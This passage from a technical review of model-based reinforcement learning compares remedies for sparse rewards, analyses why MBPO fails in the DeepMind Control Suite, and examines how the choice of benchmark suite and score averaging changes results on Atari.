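DreamSmooth leaves the agent's exploration alone and changes what the reward model has to predict. Lee and colleagues spread each reward over the neighbouring steps before storing it:

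$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1$$

The smoothing weights $f_i$ usually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 steps. With a single unsmoothed reward of 1, a model that predicts the reward one step late has a larger squared error than a model that always predicts zero. After smoothing, the late model's error is about 0.005 and the zero model's is about 0.094, so training favours the late model.

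Smoothing hardly changes the total reward of an episode because the weights add up to 1. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change which policy is best if each smoothed reward depends only on past rewards and the agent remembers its history. The proof does not cover smoothing with a bell curve, because that also uses future rewards, which depend on what the agent does next.

With bell-curve smoothing, DreamerV3 learned much faster and reached higher final scores on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, over three seeds. Smoothing also helped TD-MPC and MBPO on Hand, though both still failed on the other sparse-reward tasks. Smoothing made no real difference on seven Control Suite tasks and six Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict.

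In Crafter, smoothing the rewards made the agent worse, and Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the direction of the smoothing. Of three versions that spread each reward evenly over nearby steps, the best covered only the rewarded step and the four after it, and the worst covered that step and the four before it. A reward model that has to predict a reward in advance often predicts one that never comes.

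### Why two groups disagree about smoothing

Li and colleagues added bell-curve smoothing to MoDem on several Meta-World tasks and found no significant gain. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the two groups mean different things by "sparse".

In the three tasks where smoothing worked, the rare rewards came on top of dense ones. RoboDesk, for example, gives up to about 10 points at every step for moving objects towards their targets. The dense rewards lead the agent to the rare ones, which smoothing then helps the reward model to learn. In Li and colleagues' version of Meta-World, every reward before success is zero. Their bell curve has a standard deviation of 8 steps, so about 95% of each smoothed reward falls within 16 steps of success. A planner that looks three steps ahead at the start of a 100-step episode still finds only zero rewards.

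Bell-curve smoothing did harm on Crafter even in Lee and colleagues' own experiments, which fits this explanation because Crafter's rewards are mostly sparse. But Li and colleagues used a wider curve, a different algorithm and demonstrations, and these differences could matter too. The demonstrations may already have given the reward model enough examples of success. The algorithm alone is unlikely to explain the result, since smoothing helped TD-MPC on Hand. A direct test would remove the dense rewards from RoboDesk and compare agents with and without smoothing.

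### Shaping the reward with the agent's own estimates

SLOPE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, gives the planner a signal at every step. It relies on potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and each step's reward changes by the discounted rise or fall in potential:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

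Shaping of this form cannot change which policy is best. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $T$ grows, the first term on the right goes to zero if the potential is bounded. The rest depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

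For the drone on the five-by-five grid, the centre cell is worth 0.729 with a discount of 0.9. If the potential equals the true value, a move from there towards the goal has a shaped reward of $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0$, and a move away has a shaped reward of about −0.14. The original reward is zero for both moves, so shaping lets the agent distinguish them immediately.

Rewards for stages lack this protection. For example, an arm might earn 2 points per step for holding a cube and a single reward of 3 points for placing it, which ends the episode. With a discount of 0.95, holding the cube forever is worth 40 points, so the agent does better by never placing it. Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem because the arm can keep earning 3 points per step after it places the cube.

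The true value is not known in advance, so SLOPE uses the agent's current estimate, taken from a slowly updated copy of the value network. The guarantee therefore holds for each frozen version of the potential but not across training, because the potential keeps changing. SLOPE also makes the value estimates mildly optimistic by weighting underestimates by 0.55 in the loss and overestimates by 0.45. For a state that leads to success 10% of the time, this raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.12.

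On the five ManiSkill3 tasks, SLOPE succeeded 92% of the time using only the sparse reward and demonstrations, compared with 74% for DEMO3 with stage rewards and 55% for MoDem. Li and colleagues also tested SLOPE's two parts, shaping and optimism, separately on Peg Insertion and Pick Place. Shaping alone accounted for most of the gain over MoDem. Optimism raised the final success rate on Peg Insertion, but on Pick Place it mainly made learning faster.

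The gain must come from what the networks learn, because shaping doesn't change which plan is best. If the reward model and value function were exact, the added terms would cancel in the planner's score too, leaving plans of the same length in the same order. Shaping probably helps because it gives the reward model something to learn from at every step, whereas unshaped rewards are almost all zero.

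SLOPE derives its potential from the agent's value estimates, so its shaped reward carries little information until the agent has had some success. On a small grid task, Li and colleagues found that the signal was at first confined to the cells near the goal and took about 100 training iterations to spread back to the start. In most of their tests, demonstrations provide the first successes.

Tests without demonstrations gave smaller gains. In one task from HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks, the robot has to discover that it must jump over hurdles. SLOPE's returns on it were well above TD-MPC2's after two million steps but varied widely between runs. SLOPE's final lead was smaller in a maze from the same suite. Adding SLOPE to DreamerV3 moderately raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge after ten million steps.

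### Comparing imagined plans

Tran and Yu's own method from October 2026, SDI (sibling disagreement in imagination), uses a bonus that measures whether the agent's choice of action matters for the task, not whether a state is unfamiliar. From one state, SDI imagines five action sequences and calculates how much their predicted returns differ. It also imagines the policy's own sequence several times to measure how much that sequence's return varies by chance. The bonus is the first spread divided by the second. If the five sequences differ by 0.3 and the repeated one by 0.1, the ratio is 3, which marks a state where the choice of action matters. The bonus fades after the first success in training.

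SDI uses the same comparison to decide when to plan. A planner proposes a sequence, and the agent follows it only if its predicted return exceeds that of the policy's own sequence by more than twice the chance variation. If that variation is 0.1, the lead must exceed 0.2. This guards against plans that score well only because of model errors. After training, the policy acts without the planner.

On the ten sparse Meta-World tasks, SDI averaged 84% success, compared with 60% for R2-Dreamer, the agent it builds on, 52% for TD-MPC2 and 24% for DreamerV3. Halfway through training, SDI and R2-Dreamer were nearly level at 43% and 42%. SDI succeeded 96% of the time at picking an object out of a hole but only 35% of the time at disassembly, where DreamerV3 reached 32%. Tran and Yu also report a large lead on Adroit, but they trained on dense rewards there, so that result isn't evidence about sparse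 rewards.

The planner appears to matter more than the exploration bonus. On three tasks that need precise movements, SDI averaged 53%, but only 32% when it accepted every plan. A version with a permanent bonus and no planner averaged 6%, slightly less than R2-Dreamer's 8%. The main ablation doesn't test the selective planner without the bonus, so the bonus's contribution is unknown.

The selective planner is also unreliable. Tran and Yu restored saved states and compared the planned action with the policy's. Even among the 10% of decisions with the largest predicted advantage, the planned action did better only 42% of the time.

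### Inferring the cause from the cure

A remedy that works is evidence about the cause of failure only if it changes one thing. Smoothing comes closest because it alters only the rewards and adds no new experience, so its success on RoboDesk is good evidence that the reward model was holding the agent back. Demonstrations change more, since they both lead the agent to the reward and give the reward model and the value function examples to learn from. MoDem's success with a single demonstration suggests that exploration was the obstacle, but SLOPE improved greatly on MoDem with the same demonstrations, so on some tasks another obstacle remained.

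Plan2Explore's 5% success rate on Meta-World suggests that visiting unfamiliar states is not enough when a task requires a precise sequence of movements.

Comparing remedies with one another is harder, because no two of these studies used the same sparse tasks under the same conditions.

| Method | Tasks with sparse rewards | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | Ball in cup and two cart-pole tasks | Reward labels for all stored data |
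| Optimistic DreamerV3 | Private Eye, Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge, sparse cart-pole and acrobot | None |
| MoDem | 3 Adroit, 15 Meta-World | 5 demonstrations per task |
| DreamSmooth | RoboDesk, Hand, Earthmoving, Crafter | Dense rewards in the first three |
| SLOPE | 5 ManiSkill3, 10 Meta-World, 3 Robosuite, 2 Adroit | 5 to 100 demonstrations per task in the main tests |
| SDI | 10 Meta-World | None |

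Meta-World with rewards only for success is the closest thing to a common test, but results on it conflict. TD-MPC2 failed on all ten of Li and colleagues' Meta-World tasks but averaged 52% success on Tran and Yu's. On three of the four tasks that the two sets share, TD-MPC2 also scored 4% or less in Tran and Yu's tests. On the fourth, inserting a peg from the side, it scored 5% after 350,000 steps and 96% after 700,000, whereas Li and colleagues stopped at 500,000. Training length alone may therefore determine whether an algorithm appears to need a remedy, so a shared suite would have to fix the training budget and the number of demonstrations as well as the tasks.

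## The same algorithm on different benchmark suites

The choice of benchmark suite, like the length of training, can determine whether an algorithm succeeds or fails, even with the same code and settings. The clearest example is MBPO, which trains soft actor-critic (SAC) on a mixture of real data and short imagined rollouts. In 2019, Janner and colleagues found that it learned some MuJoCo tasks about ten times faster than earlier model-free methods, and many later algorithms build on it.

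### MBPO in Gym and in the DeepMind Control Suite

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with six seeds per task and the same settings in both suites. MBPO is SAC with extra data from a learned model, so the comparison shows the effect of that data. The model supplied 95% of each training batch and predicted only one step ahead from each real state, so errors could not build up over a rollout.

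In Gym, MBPO learned faster than SAC and finished with higher scores. In the Control Suite, MBPO never did better than a random policy in six of the 15 tasks, while SAC began improving at once. Both suites use the same physics engine and simulate similar bodies that walk, run and hop.

On the other nine tasks, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC or at about the same speed. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that model-generated data made learning less efficient on all 15 tasks, which is a stronger claim than their description of the results supports.

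It is also unclear how closely the settings matched. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil write that SAC updates its networks once per environment step and MBPO 20 times, but their table of settings lists 20 for both. If SAC made fewer updates, the extra updates could explain part of MBPO's trouble. A second experiment supports blaming the model-generated data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied its share of each batch on two of the failing tasks, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, and larger shares led to lower scores. On humanoid-stand, even a very small share lowered scores severely.

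They then repeated the comparison with ALM (Aligned Latent Models), which learns a compact code for the state and trains its policy on imagined sequences of codes. ALM builds on DDPG, a model-free learner that explores by adding noise to a deterministic policy, whereas SAC learns a stochastic policy. On the same six tasks, ALM also did no better than a random policy, but a version that trained its policy only on real data did well. So the failure is not limited to MBPO or SAC.

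### Two versions of the same robot

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) had already reported one of the failures in *Can we hop in general?*, which compared the one-legged Hopper robot in both suites, with 30 seeds per algorithm.

In Gym's version, the reward at each step is a bonus for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when the robot falls. In the Control Suite's version, the robot has one more joint, the reward is always between 0 and 1, and the episode continues for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls.

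The last difference changes the data an agent learns from. Suppose an untrained hopper falls after 50 steps. In Gym, a new episode then starts with the robot upright, so it is standing or falling in nearly all the data. In the Control Suite, the episode continues for another 950 steps while the robot lies on the floor, so 95% of the data come from a fallen robot earning zero reward. Voelcker and colleagues therefore describe the reward as effectively sparser, although an inventory of benchmarks would probably list both versions as dense.

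MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on Gym's Hopper but got no reward on the Control Suite's Hopper, where SAC made some progress. Voelcker and colleagues also ran Gym's Hopper without early termination. MBPO did poorly, while SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. Early termination therefore affects MBPO's performance, but some other feature of the Control Suite must cause ALM to fail there.

The suites also differ in their physics settings. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report that Gym's humanoid has stiffer, more heavily damped joints, a shorter time step and a more accurate method of computing motion than the other suite's. None of these differences explains all the results. The two-legged walker has the same joint damping and rotational inertia in both suites. MBPO did fairly well on both versions, but ALM learned only Gym's.

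Differences between suites affect model-free methods too. Voelcker and colleagues tested DIAYN, a model-free algorithm that learns a set of distinct behaviours without any reward. Its developers had reported hopping and other movements in Gym, but in the Control Suite the robot moved into a fixed pose and stayed there. Because episodes never ended early, DIAYN could make its behaviours distinct just by holding different poses.

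The algorithms rank differently on the two suites. Both suites have little randomness or hidden information, so neither property can explain these reversals. The properties usually used to describe a benchmark therefore hardly distinguish the two suites.

### Repairs that did not work

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first suspected the learned model. They measured its error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer:

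$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \times 100\%$$

Here $y$ is the real next observation and reward, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. On all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. On the failing Control Suite tasks it stayed above 25%, and on the hopper tasks it stayed above 100%. A model that output only zeros would have an error of exactly 100%, so the hopper models did worse than an all-zero prediction, even on their own training data.

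Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried several repairs.

| Change | Result in the Control Suite |
|---|---|
| 174 combinations of model size, learning rate and similar settings, in 441 runs on two tasks | None learned consistently |
| The simulator itself in place of the learned model | Learned where MBPO had failed, but did not reliably beat SAC on four of six tasks |
| Layer normalisation, which limits extreme outputs, in the value network | Less extreme value estimates, but no consistent lead over SAC |
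| Restarting the model's network every 20,000 steps | No visible difference |
| Restarting SAC's networks inside MBPO every 20,000 steps | Large gains on both four-legged tasks, some gain on humanoid-walk, none elsewhere |

The restarts address a known problem in which networks become worse at learning from new data after long training. They helped MBPO beat ordinary SAC on the four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same restarts did even better.

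The most surprising result was that MBPO did not consistently beat SAC in the Control Suite even with perfect one-step predictions, although in Gym it beats SAC with an imperfect learned model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap is fundamental and that modern techniques cannot close it.

They had good reason to be pessimistic after 441 runs, but the search did not vary what the model had to predict. It varied the model's size, how often the model trained and how much data it generated.

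### The cost of checking

By late 2024, researchers had cited the MBPO paper about 1,000 times. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tested MBPO in the Control Suite, and only Voelcker and colleagues had reported the gap, on a single task. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil blame this partly on computing costs. The original code takes at least half a second per environment step, by their estimate. Their figure comparing MBPO with SAC on the six failing tasks needed six seeds of 500,000 steps per task:

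$$0.5 \text{ s} \times 500{,}000 \times 6 \times 6 = 9{,}000{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 104 \text{ days}$$

The MBPO runs in a single figure would take 104 days on one graphics processor. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rewrote MBPO to run more of the work in parallel, which cut the time to about four days. Without the faster code, they could hardly have tried so many repairs.

Some later variants are just as slow. Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, timed MACURA, a variant of MBPO that limits its rollouts where the model is uncertain. One run of 500,000 steps took 33 to 104 hours, depending on the Gym task. Their method took three to five hours and learned at least as quickly, mainly because MACURA updates its networks far more often. On the humanoid task, MACURA makes 20 updates per step, compared with one for their method.

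Computing time cannot fully explain why the gap went unreported until 2024. At half a second per step, one MBPO run on a Control Suite task takes about three days, and a single run on hopper-stand would have shown a flat learning curve. A reproducibility study of MBPO appeared in 2020 but did not report the gap. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also blame weak incentives to re-examine well-known methods. The habit of comparing new methods on familiar suites probably contributed too.

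### Mismatched scales

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), the same two researchers, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, examined how MBPO's model learns and found a likely cause of the failures. They count seven failing tasks rather than six: two with the hopper, three with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot.

To study the model separately from MBPO's failing policy, the researchers trained SAC agents, saved the data, and fed it to MBPO's model gradually, as if an agent were collecting it. On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero, although the data contained rewards far above zero.

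They traced this to how MBPO sets up the prediction problem. A single network predicts both the change in the state and the reward. MBPO rescales the network's inputs to a common range but not its target outputs, so a target with large values dominates the training loss.

For example, suppose the network predicts a change in joint velocity that is typically about 10, and a reward that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the true reward at one step is 0.8, predicting zero reward adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the squared error. Getting the velocity change wrong by 1, or 10%, adds 1. Correcting that small velocity error therefore reduces the squared error more than learning to predict the reward perfectly.

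Now divide each output by its standard deviation, 10 for the velocity change and 0.25 for the reward. The error of 1 in velocity becomes 0.1 and adds 0.01. The missed reward becomes 3.2 and adds about 10, roughly 1,000 times as much, so the network has a strong reason to learn the reward. (MBPO's real loss also divides each squared error by a variance that the network predicts. This could correct the imbalance in principle, but it did not do so on humanoid-stand.)

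The error then spreads to the value function. With a discount of 0.99, a policy that receives a reward of 0.8 at every step has a value of 80. If 95% of the training data have a reward of 0 and 5% have the true reward of 0.8, the average reward is 0.04 and the learned value is about 4, so standing looks barely better than falling over. The real runs were often worse, with learned values that collapsed to zero or fell to around −100 million.

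Gym's larger rewards make the problem harder to see. A good Half Cheetah agent earns more than ten points per step, so the reward contributes much more to the loss than it does in the Control Suite, where the reward never exceeds 1 per step.

Kubo and colleagues, like Moerland and colleagues, write that the reward is typically easier to learn than the dynamics. On humanoid-stand, the agent received plenty of nonzero rewards, but the model still failed to learn them.

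### Predicting changes instead of states

Rescaling the outputs let MBPO learn something on humanoid-stand, but it still lagged behind SAC. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil noticed that the model's estimated uncertainty was far higher there than on Walker2d, a Gym task where MBPO works. They suspected the cause was the common choice of predicting the change $s' - s$ and adding it to the current state instead of predicting the next state $s'$ directly.

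Predicting the change in state works well when the state moves slowly. If a joint angle goes from 1.00 to 1.02 in one case and from 1.50 to 1.53 in another, the changes are 0.02 and 0.03. A model that always predicts a change of 0.025 is off by 0.005 in each case.

When movements are abrupt, predicting the next state directly works better than predicting the change. Suppose a foot hits the floor and stops, once from a velocity of −2 and once from −6. The next velocity is 0 both times, so a network that predicts it directly has a constant target. The changes are +2 and +6. A network that has not yet learned how the change depends on the earlier velocity predicts their average, +4, with a variance of 4. Adding +4 to the current velocities gives +2 and −2, so the predicted foot bounces up in one case and keeps sinking in the other. This example is only an illustration, because the paper measures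 the extra variance but does not derive its source.

Switching to direct prediction greatly reduced the model's reported variance on humanoid-stand. That drop alone is weak evidence of better predictions, because rescaling affects the two targets differently. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the data but changes by only about 0.01 per step, and the model predicts it to within 0.005. After rescaling, this error is 1% of a standard deviation for direct prediction and 50% for predicted changes, although the physical error is the same. The agent's scores also rose when it trained with the new model, which is stronger evidence.

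### How much the repair restored

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the combination of separately rescaled outputs and direct prediction FTFL ("Fixing That Free Lunch"). They tested each change alone on all seven failing tasks, with three seeds per version. Rescaling brought modest gains, and direct prediction left the scores close to random. With both changes, the same settings as before and six seeds, MBPO beat SAC on the three humanoid and two four-legged tasks. It also kept its strong results on the six Gym tasks. It is still unknown how FTFL does on the eight Control Suite tasks where MBPO had already learned something.

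Two of MBPO's descendants, MACURA and M2AC, also learned on humanoid-stand after Barkley and Fridovich-Keil applied FTFL to their model. With MBPO's usual model, neither had improved on a random policy. MACURA discards predictions when the model is too uncertain. M2AC keeps only the more certain half of its predictions and lowers their rewards according to the remaining uncertainty. Filters like these can fail when the reward is wrong throughout. If all the networks in an ensemble predict a reward near zero, their predictions agree, and the filter has little basis for rejecting them.

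Neither hopper task recovered. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect a touch sensor in the hopper's foot, whose reading jumps when the foot meets the ground. The model predicts a single bell curve for each output, which fits such jumps poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but still fell short on hopper-hop. Poor predictions probably don't explain the whole gap, because MBPO had also trailed SAC on the hopper when it used the simulator itself as its model.

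Calling the gap fundamental was therefore too strong. On five of the seven tasks, the gap came from two choices about the model's targets that suited Gym. Nobody has yet found its full cause on the hopper. The perfect-model experiment still shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee better performance than SAC.

### Model-generated data that helps

Two other algorithms performed better with model-generated data in the Control Suite. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) replaced only 5% of each training batch with one-step predictions from a world model similar to TD-MPC2's. They focused on the suite's hardest tasks, with humanoid and dog bodies, and used ten seeds.

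The model is meant to fix a weakness in learning from old data. To update the value of a state, the agent needs the value of the action its current policy would take next. If no earlier policy tried that action there, the value is a guess. The policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to pick ones whose values are overestimated. A model can predict what those untried actions would lead to.

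As the number of updates per step increased, scores on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without the generated data but held steady or rose with it. The benefit disappeared when the model simulated random actions instead of the policy's own, which supports the explanation.

This result seems to conflict with the one on humanoid-stand, where even the smallest amount of MBPO's data severely hurt performance. The difference is probably due to the models. MAD-TD's model predicts a compact code whose entries always lie between 0 and 1, the same range as the Control Suite's rewards. That may protect it from the mismatch that ruined MBPO's reward predictions, though the MAD-TD experiments did not test this.

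Kubo and colleagues' method, DHMBPO, builds directly on MBPO. It runs the model for 20 steps to generate states that the current policy would visit, then for five more steps from those states to estimate values and improve the policy. Using the same settings throughout, it learned five Gym tasks and 18 Control Suite tasks. Halfway through training in the Control Suite, its typical score was well above DreamerV3's, and its results varied less than TD-MPC2's. It rescales its outputs, as FTFL does, but still predicts changes in the state, so predicting changes may be harmful only in combination with other features of MBPO.

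### One agent on four suites

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compared several algorithms on 118 tasks, with ten seeds per task and fixed settings for each algorithm. Their agent, MR.Q, combines elements of model-based and model-free methods. It learns to predict the reward, whether the episode ends and an encoding of the next state, but it never plans or generates imagined rollouts. It uses these predictions only to train the network that encodes states and actions, and a model-free method learns the value function and policy.

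The table gives average scores. Gym scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the score of TD3, the model-free method that Wang and colleagues also tested. Control Suite scores are out of 1,000, and Atari scores are human-normalised. The last column shows the strongest of the other model-free methods on each suite.

| Suite | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | Other model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
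| Gym, 5 tasks | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| Control Suite from states, 28 tasks | 835 | 783 | 530 | 566 (TD7) |
| Control Suite from images, 28 tasks | 602 | 492 | 463 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari, 57 games | 2.54 | not run | 3.74 | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

TD7 was the best method in Gym but scored far below TD-MPC2 in the Control Suite. DreamerV3 led on Atari but did worse than TD3 in Gym. Fujimoto and colleagues describe "a striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks" and warn that success on one suite may not carry over to another. The Atari runs were mildly random because they used sticky actions, but the rankings also changed between Gym and the Control Suite, which had no such randomness.

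The baselines' settings and the handling of early termination both affect the rankings. Each baseline kept its developers' recommended settings, which gave it an advantage on the suite where they had tuned it. DreamerV3 ran in Gym with its Control Suite settings, and TD7 ran in the Control Suite with its Gym settings. The main version of TD-MPC2's code does not handle episodes that end early, so Fujimoto and colleagues used a separate version for Gym.

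Their results also bear on the tasks where MBPO failed. These are average scores out of 1,000 after 500,000 decisions.

| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stand | 747 | 952 | 951 |
| Hopper, hop | 116 | 425 | 251 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5 | 658 | 868 |
| Humanoid, walk | 1 | 754 | 662 |
| Humanoid, run | 0 | 181 | 200 |
| Four-legged, walk | 193 | 963 | 963 |
| Four-legged, run | 130 | 942 | 947 |

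Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had cited DreamerV3 as proof that an agent can learn from imagined data in the Control Suite. It learned hopper-stand but learned nothing on the humanoid tasks within this budget. On Gym's humanoid it scored 4,217, which was 82% of TD3's score, so its performance also differs between the suites. TD-MPC2 did much better on all seven tasks, but its success is weak evidence about training on imagined data because it learns its value function from real experience and uses its model to plan.

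Fujimoto and colleagues also changed parts of MR.Q one at a time and measured the effect on each suite. MR.Q predicts the reward by spreading probability over a range of possible values, which copes with both small and large rewards. Replacing this with an ordinary squared-error loss raised the average Gym score by 0.10, which is within the margin of error, but lowered the average Atari score by 0.79, most of a human player's score. Training the predictions on one step instead of five raised the Gym score by 0.07 and lowered the Atari score by 0.33. A researcher who tuned MR.Q only in Gym would probably have made both changes.

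Removing the predictions altogether lowered the average on every suite, by 0.56 in Gym and 0.78 on Atari. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest, from results like these, that the most valuable part of a world model may be the representation the agent learns from it, and that planning and imagined rollouts may be unnecessary on common benchmarks. They add that more complex tasks may be needed to see a reliable benefit from planning.

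DreamerV3's lead on Atari counts somewhat against this view, but its network had 40 times as many parameters, which could explain the lead even if imagined rollouts contributed nothing. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q isn't equipped for hard exploration. MR.Q scored 50 to DreamerV3's 1,310 on Montezuma's Revenge, and 100 to 3,046 on Private Eye. It did better on Freeway, another game with rare rewards, scoring 32 to DreamerV3's 19.

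## How the choice of games and averages changes the result

Even within one suite, the result also depends on how researchers combine scores from many games into one number. Optimistic DreamerV3, Mete and colleagues' remedy for sparse rewards, raised DreamerV3's average human-normalised score on Atari 100k from 97% to 153%. The paper gives three summaries of the method's ten runs on every game, so readers can check where the gain came from.

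### One average, game by game

In Krull, random play scores 1,598 points and a human 2,666. DreamerV3 averaged 8,320, so its human-normalised score is

$$\frac{8320 - 1598}{2666 - 1598} = 6.29 = 629\%$$

The optimistic version averaged 16,816, or 1,425%. Because all 26 games count equally, this rise of 796 percentage points adds 796/26, or 30.6 points, to the overall mean. The same calculation for the other games gives the following.

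| Game | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 629% | 1,425% | +30.6 |
| Up N Down | 219% | 817% | +23.0 |
| Road Runner | 144% | 203% | +2.3 |
| Boxing | 661% | 619% | −1.6 |
| Private Eye | 1.2% | 2.4% | +0.04 |
| Freeway | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The other 20 games together | | | +0.9 |

Krull and Up N Down account for 53.6 of the 55.2 points, and neither is a sparse-reward game. Mete and colleagues class Up N Down as dense, and even random play scores more than 1,500 in Krull. Across the whole suite, the optimistic version did better on 14 games and worse on 11, and both agents scored zero on Freeway.

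Krull dominates the mean because a human beats random play by only 1,068 points there, compared with 69,546 in Private Eye, so one point in Krull counts 65 times as much. Krull's gain raised the mean as much as bringing eight games from random play to human level would have.

The gain in Krull also came from very few runs. The interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the results, fell from 8,737 to 7,213. With ten runs, it averages the middle six, which total 43,280 points out of 168,160 for all ten. Neither of the two lowest runs can exceed that average, so the two highest must have averaged at least 55,000. The other eight averaged at most 7,213, less than DreamerV3's 8,320. The gain in Up N Down was spread over more runs, since the median score rose from 14,185 to 51,325.

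Krull also accounted for all of the gain in the optimistic version of STORM. That version's mean rose 4.8 points, from 75.9% to 80.7%, and Krull alone added 5.1 points.

### What each average hides

The table below summarises the same 26 games in six ways.

| Summary | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97.5% | 152.7% |
| Mean without Krull and Up N Down | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| Mean, with each game's interquartile mean over runs | 92.5% | 107.9% |
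| Median game | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Interquartile mean of the games | 37.2% | 39.1% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The mean is sensitive to a few very high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that DreamerV2 scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which adds about 91 percentage points to its mean over 55 games. Improving from random play to human level on Private Eye would add only 3.8 points to a mean over 26 games.

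The median is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th scores when the games are ranked. It isn't affected by how high Krull's score is or how low the worst scores are. DreamerV3's 12 lowest scores could all fall to zero and its median would still be 22.9%.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise because it resists outliers and needs fewer runs than the median. They pool the runs from all games before dropping the top and bottom quarters. Mete and colleagues did not print every run, so the table instead averages each game's runs first, then drops the six highest and six lowest games. For both agents, this average excludes Freeway and Private Eye, the two games that best test whether an agent can find rare rewards.

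Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from human level, with no credit for exceeding it. This measure does include Freeway, as a shortfall of 100%. The optimistic version improved by 0.4 points on this measure.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, recommended dividing each score by the human world record instead of an ordinary player's score, and capping the result at 100%. The record in Krull is 104,100, so Krull's gain would shrink from 30.6 points to 0.3. Private Eye would still contribute only about 0.03. Capping stops one game from dominating the average, but it gives no extra weight to games where every agent scores near zero.

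### Games that favour agents over humans

In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) split the 26 games into two groups of 13, using the average human-normalised score of four model-based agents (IRIS, TWM, DreamerV3 and STORM). They called a game "agent-optimal" if this average exceeded 75% and "human-optimal" otherwise. The highest averages were in Boxing (635%) and Krull (533%), and the lowest were in Private Eye (3.2%) and Seaquest (1.4%).

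The earlier agents that reached a mean of about 100% beat the human score on only 8 to 11 games. DIAMOND had the best overall mean, 146%, but did worse than any other agent on the human-optimal games. Its averages on the two groups differed by a factor of 21, which, combined with the overall mean, implies about 13% on the human-optimal games and 279% on the others.

To stop one group from hiding the other, Lim and colleagues combine the two averages, $a$ and $h$, with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

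$$\text{Sym-HNS} = \frac{2ah}{a + h}$$

DIAMOND's combined score is about 25%. For Optimistic DreamerV3, the average rose from 183% to 293% on the agent-optimal games but only from 12.4% to 12.7% on the human-optimal games, and the combined score rose from 23% to 24%.

However, the two groups do not separate dense rewards from sparse ones. Freeway is agent-optimal, at 75%, because some of the four agents learned it, even though DreamerV3 scores zero. A human-normalised score near zero can mean that the agent found many rewards but the human did much better, as in Seaquest, or that the agent never found the rewards, as in Private Eye. DreamerV3 scored 708 points in Seaquest, ten times as many as random play, but this is only 1.5% because the human score is 42,055. In Private Eye, half of its runs scored about 100 points or less.

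The grouping also depends on whose results are used. In Mete and colleagues' runs, DreamerV3 by itself exceeds 75% on only nine of the 13 agent-optimal games, falling short on Gopher, Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Lim and colleagues suggest that human-optimal games are harder because they have more possible actions and more shooting, where the result of a shot depends on timing. That may be so, but a low human score is enough to put a game in the agent-optimal group.

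In a follow-up, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, replaced the two groups with a harmonic mean over all games, after adding 0.1 to each score so that zeros do not break the formula:

$$\text{Har-HNS} = \frac{N}{\dfrac{1}{x_1 + 0.1} + \dots + \dfrac{1}{x_N + 0.1}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the agent's human-normalised scores on the $N$ games. This average does respond to the lowest-scoring games. If DreamerV3 in Mete and colleagues' table learned Freeway to human level, the average would rise by 11%. The entire gain on Krull raises it by 0.1%.

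DIAMOND and the JEDI agent have similar scores by the ordinary mean, but they do well on different games. Part of JEDI's score may come from selection, because its paper reports the better result from two batch sizes for each game. Even if batch size made no difference, picking the better of two noisy averages would raise the reported score, typically by a little over half their standard deviation.

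### The same agent on Breakout

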